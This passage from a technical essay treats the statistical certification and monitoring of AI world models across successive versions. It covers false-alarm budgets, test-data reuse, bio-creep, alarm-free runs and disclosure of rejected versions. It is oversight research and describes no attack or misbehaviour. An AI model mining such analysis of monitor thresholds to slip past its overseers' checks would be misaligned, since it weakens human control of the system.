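A system may go through many versions of its world model, each with its own monitor. To keep the total probability of a false alarm at or below α, the engineers can give version j a level of α/2ʲ, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With α = 0.05, version 5 has a level of about 0.0016. The bound on harm before an alarm is proportional to 1 divided by the level, so for version 5 it is 640 times ε before other factors.

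Other schedules shrink more slowly. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) discusses several for self-modifying AI systems. The table shows the resulting multiple of ε, again before other factors.

| Version | α/2ʲ | α/(j(j + 1)) | 6α/(π²j²) | α/20, for at most 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 33 | 400 |
| 5 | 640 | 600 | 820 | 400 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 2,200 | 3,300 | 400 |
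| 20 | 21 million | 8,400 | 13,000 | 400 |

Dividing the budget in this way can make the system less safe, because a stricter limit on false alarms also delays true ones. The earlier example had ε = 10⁻⁸, ρ = 10, 300 alternatives and a fallback that fails once in 1,000 takeovers. In that example, if five wrong versions follow one another and every monitor uses the 5% level, the total probability of harm before an alarm is at most 0.3%. With levels of α/2ʲ, that bound rises to 3.7%, while the risk from false alarms across five correct versions falls from 0.025% to at most 0.005%. For these numbers, the engineers should keep the 5% level and accept more false alarms.

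Engineers can also set a budget for wrongly approving new versions, as they can for repairs before deployment. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies such a budget to AI systems that analyse data and keep changing. It is more useful than a budget for false alarms and has a smaller downside. Certifying a failure rate of 0.001 takes about 6,500 trials without a failure at an error level of 0.16%, compared with 3,000 at 5%. Lowering the error level this much makes the test about twice as long, whereas the same change in a monitor's false-alarm level makes the bound on harm 32 times as large.

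### Fresh data or old evidence

Sun and colleagues test every version on newly simulated data. In one example, an AI system decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app, and its false-positive rate reached 18.3% without validation, compared with at most 4.4% with it. They can generate unlimited data because they specify the conditions under which a launch would be a mistake. Engineers checking whether a world model matches the world need real observations, which are slower to collect.

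In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) study how to test successive versions of medical software on the same data. The developer learns only whether each version passed. With five versions, there are 31 possible combinations of a version and its earlier results, so a Bonferroni correction means testing each at 0.05/31, or about 0.0016. Feng and colleagues improve on this by passing an approved version's error allowance on to later tests and by accounting for the fact that successive versions often behave alike.

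Reusing test data makes sense if the old model was wrong from the start and the world has stayed the same. If a change in the world caused the alarm, the old test data describe conditions that no longer exist. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series of updates assume that all the data come from the same distribution.

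Engineers could also argue that the new version is no worse than the old one, so the old version's safety record supports it too. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this argument to an autonomous vehicle that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The argument's strength depends on how sure the assessors are that the new conditions are no worse. If they are 80% sure, the old record alone cannot guarantee more than 80% confidence in the new claim, however many miles it covers, and after an alarm even 80% may be hard to defend.

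Small losses can also add up over a series of such comparisons. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep" and notes that testing each version against the current one at a fixed level gives no guarantee on the error rate. If each version's failure rate may be 10% higher than the last, five updates can raise it by 61%. Comparing each version with a fixed standard avoids this.

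### Whether a long quiet run justifies a lower figure

The proof's stated failure probability, ε, should stay the same even if the monitor raises no alarm for years and the operator wants to lower it, because ε follows from the model and the policy. The absence of alarms can only make it more likely that the model is right, so an estimate of the real risk may move down towards ε.

How much the probability that the model is wrong falls without an alarm depends on which errors the monitor can detect. Suppose that probability starts at 10%, and the monitor can eventually detect half of the possible errors. The other half are like the 88% success rate on the windy line, which usually never triggers an alarm. The probability that the model is wrong then falls only to about 5.5%, however long the monitor runs without an alarm.

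A run without actual harm is more direct evidence. After n independent hours without an overflow, the 95% upper bound on the tank's hourly overflow rate is about 3/n, and the operator can update it every hour without a further correction. If the true rate is p, the bound becomes false only if the tank runs for about 3/p hours without an overflow, which has a probability of about 5%. But it would take about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, for this record alone to support the model's rate of 0.0001. If the operator wants an estimate instead of a bound, there is also a risk of bias, because Shin and colleagues showed that averages from runs without a crossing are biased. If the monitor looks for high failure rates, the observed rate in such a run is too low on average.

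After a period without alarms, it is often more reasonable for the regulator to extend the system's permission to operate than to lower the stated risk per hour. Rushby and colleagues describe aircraft certifiers extending permission in this way.

### What to disclose about rejected versions

Two systems can have the same ε and the same clean test record even if one is running its first model and the other its fifth. If each of a team's models had only a 10% chance of rejection, four rejections in a row would have a probability of one in 10,000, so a regulator should assume that the fifth model's chance of rejection is higher than 10%. The regulator should consider the number of earlier models rejected rather than the share, because every earlier model in such a series has been rejected by definition.

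Wu and colleagues require developers to number every test and reserve its error allowance before seeing any results. Failed and interrupted tests still count, and restarting the software must not reset the numbering. A certificate for a new world model could apply the same rule and disclose:

- every earlier version, with its stated ε, its monitor's false-alarm level and how long it ran before the alarm;
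- any harm that occurred before or after each alarm, including failures of the fallback;
- the confidence set for the time of the change, and which data the engineers used to fit and test the new model;
- how many candidates they tried after each alarm, and how much of the error budget remains.

These disclosures depend on detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version and operating conditions with every decision a vehicle's safety monitor makes, though they concede this may not always be practical. Without the version number, an assessor could credit a new model with safe hours accumulated by a rejected one.
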